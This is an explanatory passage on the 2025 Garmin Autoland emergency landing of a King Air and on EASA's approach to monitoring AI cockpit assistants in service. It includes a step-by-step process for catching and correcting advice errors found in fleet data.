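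An emergency in December 2025 provided some in-service evidence about a simple fallback, Garmin Autoland. The system uses conventional automation, with no learned model, to choose an airport, fly there and land. Garmin designed it mainly for when the pilot can no longer fly.

On 20 December, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, as McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. The operator said this happened at 23,000 feet, according to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025). The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the aircraft's emergency descent mode started automatically. The pilots then decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*,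 and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the Autoland system "was activated" (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). Garmin confirmed that this was Autoland's first use outside tests and demonstrations. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported at the time that the NTSB was still gathering information to decide whether to investigate.

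The event only partly matched the situation Autoland was designed for. A loss of pressure can make pilots unconscious within minutes, so an automatic descent was a reasonable response. But these pilots were conscious and capable, and used Autoland as a precaution. Autoland did not need to determine why the cabin had lost pressure or how the pilots were feeling, because landing soon was a good response whatever the cause or their condition. The pilots could also have taken over, so an unnecessary activation would have done little harm.

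However, the aircraft could still fly normally and had a suitable airport within reach. Autoland would have been much less useful after the engine failures on flight 1549 or the loss of hydraulics on United 232. One success is also very little evidence of reliability. On its own, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% at the usual level of confidence, so the main reasons to trust Autoland are still Garmin's tests and the system's certification.

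### Adding a new event to the list, the tests and the fleet

Within days, the operator corrected early reports that the King Air's pilot had been incapacitated. A developer who had relied on those reports would have recorded the wrong event, so learning from events in service has to start with finding out what happened.

EASA already requires the holder of a design approval to collect and analyse in-service data, and to report and investigate conditions that may be unsafe. If a condition proves unsafe, EASA and the holder decide what operators must do and by when, and EASA makes the action compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive.

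EASA adds "continuous safety assessment" for AI systems. It told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. Developers have to retrain models on the ground and introduce each update through a controlled, documented change. In its September 2026 paper, EASA also advises authorities to ask how developers will detect changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

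A detector that raises too many false alarms for the cockpit can still be useful for this purpose, because it can record unusual cases without alerting the crew. In a fleet that makes 5,000 flights a day, the detector from the earlier example would record about 50 ordinary cases a day and one unfamiliar case every two days. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours a day, which a team of three could manage. Analysts should also review pilots' reports and a random sample of unflagged flights to learn what the detector misses.

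Suppose the analysts find a flight on which the controller changed the runway just after take-off and an engine then failed. The assistant gave advice for the old runway. The developer could deal with it in these steps:

1. Save the inputs, the advice, the software version and what the crew did.
2. Decide what was missing. If the ODD included the combination but the training data did not, the model needs more data. If nobody had made a runway change a parameter during the climb, the developer has to correct the ODD as well.
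3. Warn crews, or switch off the affected advice, until a correction is ready.
4. Add the event to the list, and ask pilots what good advice would have been, including in other phases of flight and together with other faults.
5. Write tests for the original case and for several variations, and keep some of the variations from the engineers who retrain the model.
6. Repeat the old tests as well, in case the update has made other advice worse.
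7. Release the update to a few aircraft first, then to the rest, and watch for the same event.

The temporary warning matters because the other steps can take months. If the event happens once in 200,000 flights, this fleet will encounter it every 40 days on average. An update that takes six months would arrive after four or five more crews had faced it, whereas a written warning could reach crews within days.

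All this requires recordings of what pilots said and did in an emergency. The European Cockpit Association wants pilots to consent collectively to any use of such data, and wants rules against using it to punish them. Without that protection, pilots might avoid using the assistant when something unusual happens, and the developer would lose the records most likely to contain an event missing from the list.
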